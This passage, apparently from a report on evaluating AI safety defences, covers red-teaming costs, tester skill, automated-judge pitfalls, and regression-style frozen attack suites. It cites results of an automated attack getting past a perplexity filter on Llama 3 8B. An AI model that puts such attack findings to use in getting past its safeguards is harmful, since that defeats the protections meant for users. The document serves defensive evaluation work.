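A realistic promise might therefore be to block every confirmed attack and a stated set of its variants within 24 hours, and to rerun all earlier attacks on the patched version. Customers could check this against dated incident records. The promise offers little protection against attacks that nobody notices or harm that a patch can't undo, such as stolen data.

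### Cost, skill and the use of frozen suites

Live tests are expensive, and their results depend on who runs them. Rando, Zhang and colleagues add in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that companies often update their models without announcing it, which makes it nearly impossible to reproduce results or compare defences. They also warn about a problem with automated judges that affects frozen suites just as much. A defence that contains the same judge as the test will get a perfect score, even if it misses many harmful answers.

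Chen and colleagues show how much an attack's success depends on the attacker's skill. Their automated attack beat Llama 3 8B protected by a filter for improbable text 88% of the time. It succeeded only 8% of the time when they optimised it against the model without the filter, and 9% when the search and the final test split the text into tokens differently. Adding a standard technique that guides the search by gradients reduced the rate from 88% to an average of 43% over three runs (42%, 82% and 4%). A tester who made one of these choices could easily have concluded that the filter worked.

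This is a good reason to distrust claims that a system is safe because attacks on it failed, but a much weaker reason to distrust reports of successful attacks. Once testers have found a successful attack, others can rerun it without the skill to discover it, as long as the developer keeps the tested version available.

Developers can also reduce the effect of red-teamers' skill by having the same people attack the old and new versions in random order, without knowing which is which. The results still depend on the team, but a difference between the versions is less likely to come from a difference in skill.

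Frozen suites can keep the cost down. Developers can rerun recorded attacks after every change, just as software engineers use regression testing to check that old bugs have not come back. If a new version fails on 50 of 1,000 attacks that the old version resisted, the developer knows that something has gone wrong before paying anyone to attack it. Live attackers can then concentrate on versions that pass.

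This works even if the developer has trained the model on the recorded attacks, because it only checks that known attacks still fail. It requires repeated runs, since a model's answers vary. If an attack works 10% of the time, single runs on two equally vulnerable versions will give different results 18% of the time.

When live attackers find a new attack, developers can add it to the suite in a separate, dated part and leave the older parts unchanged. They can then compare scores on the older parts across versions, while the newer parts cover what attackers have found since.
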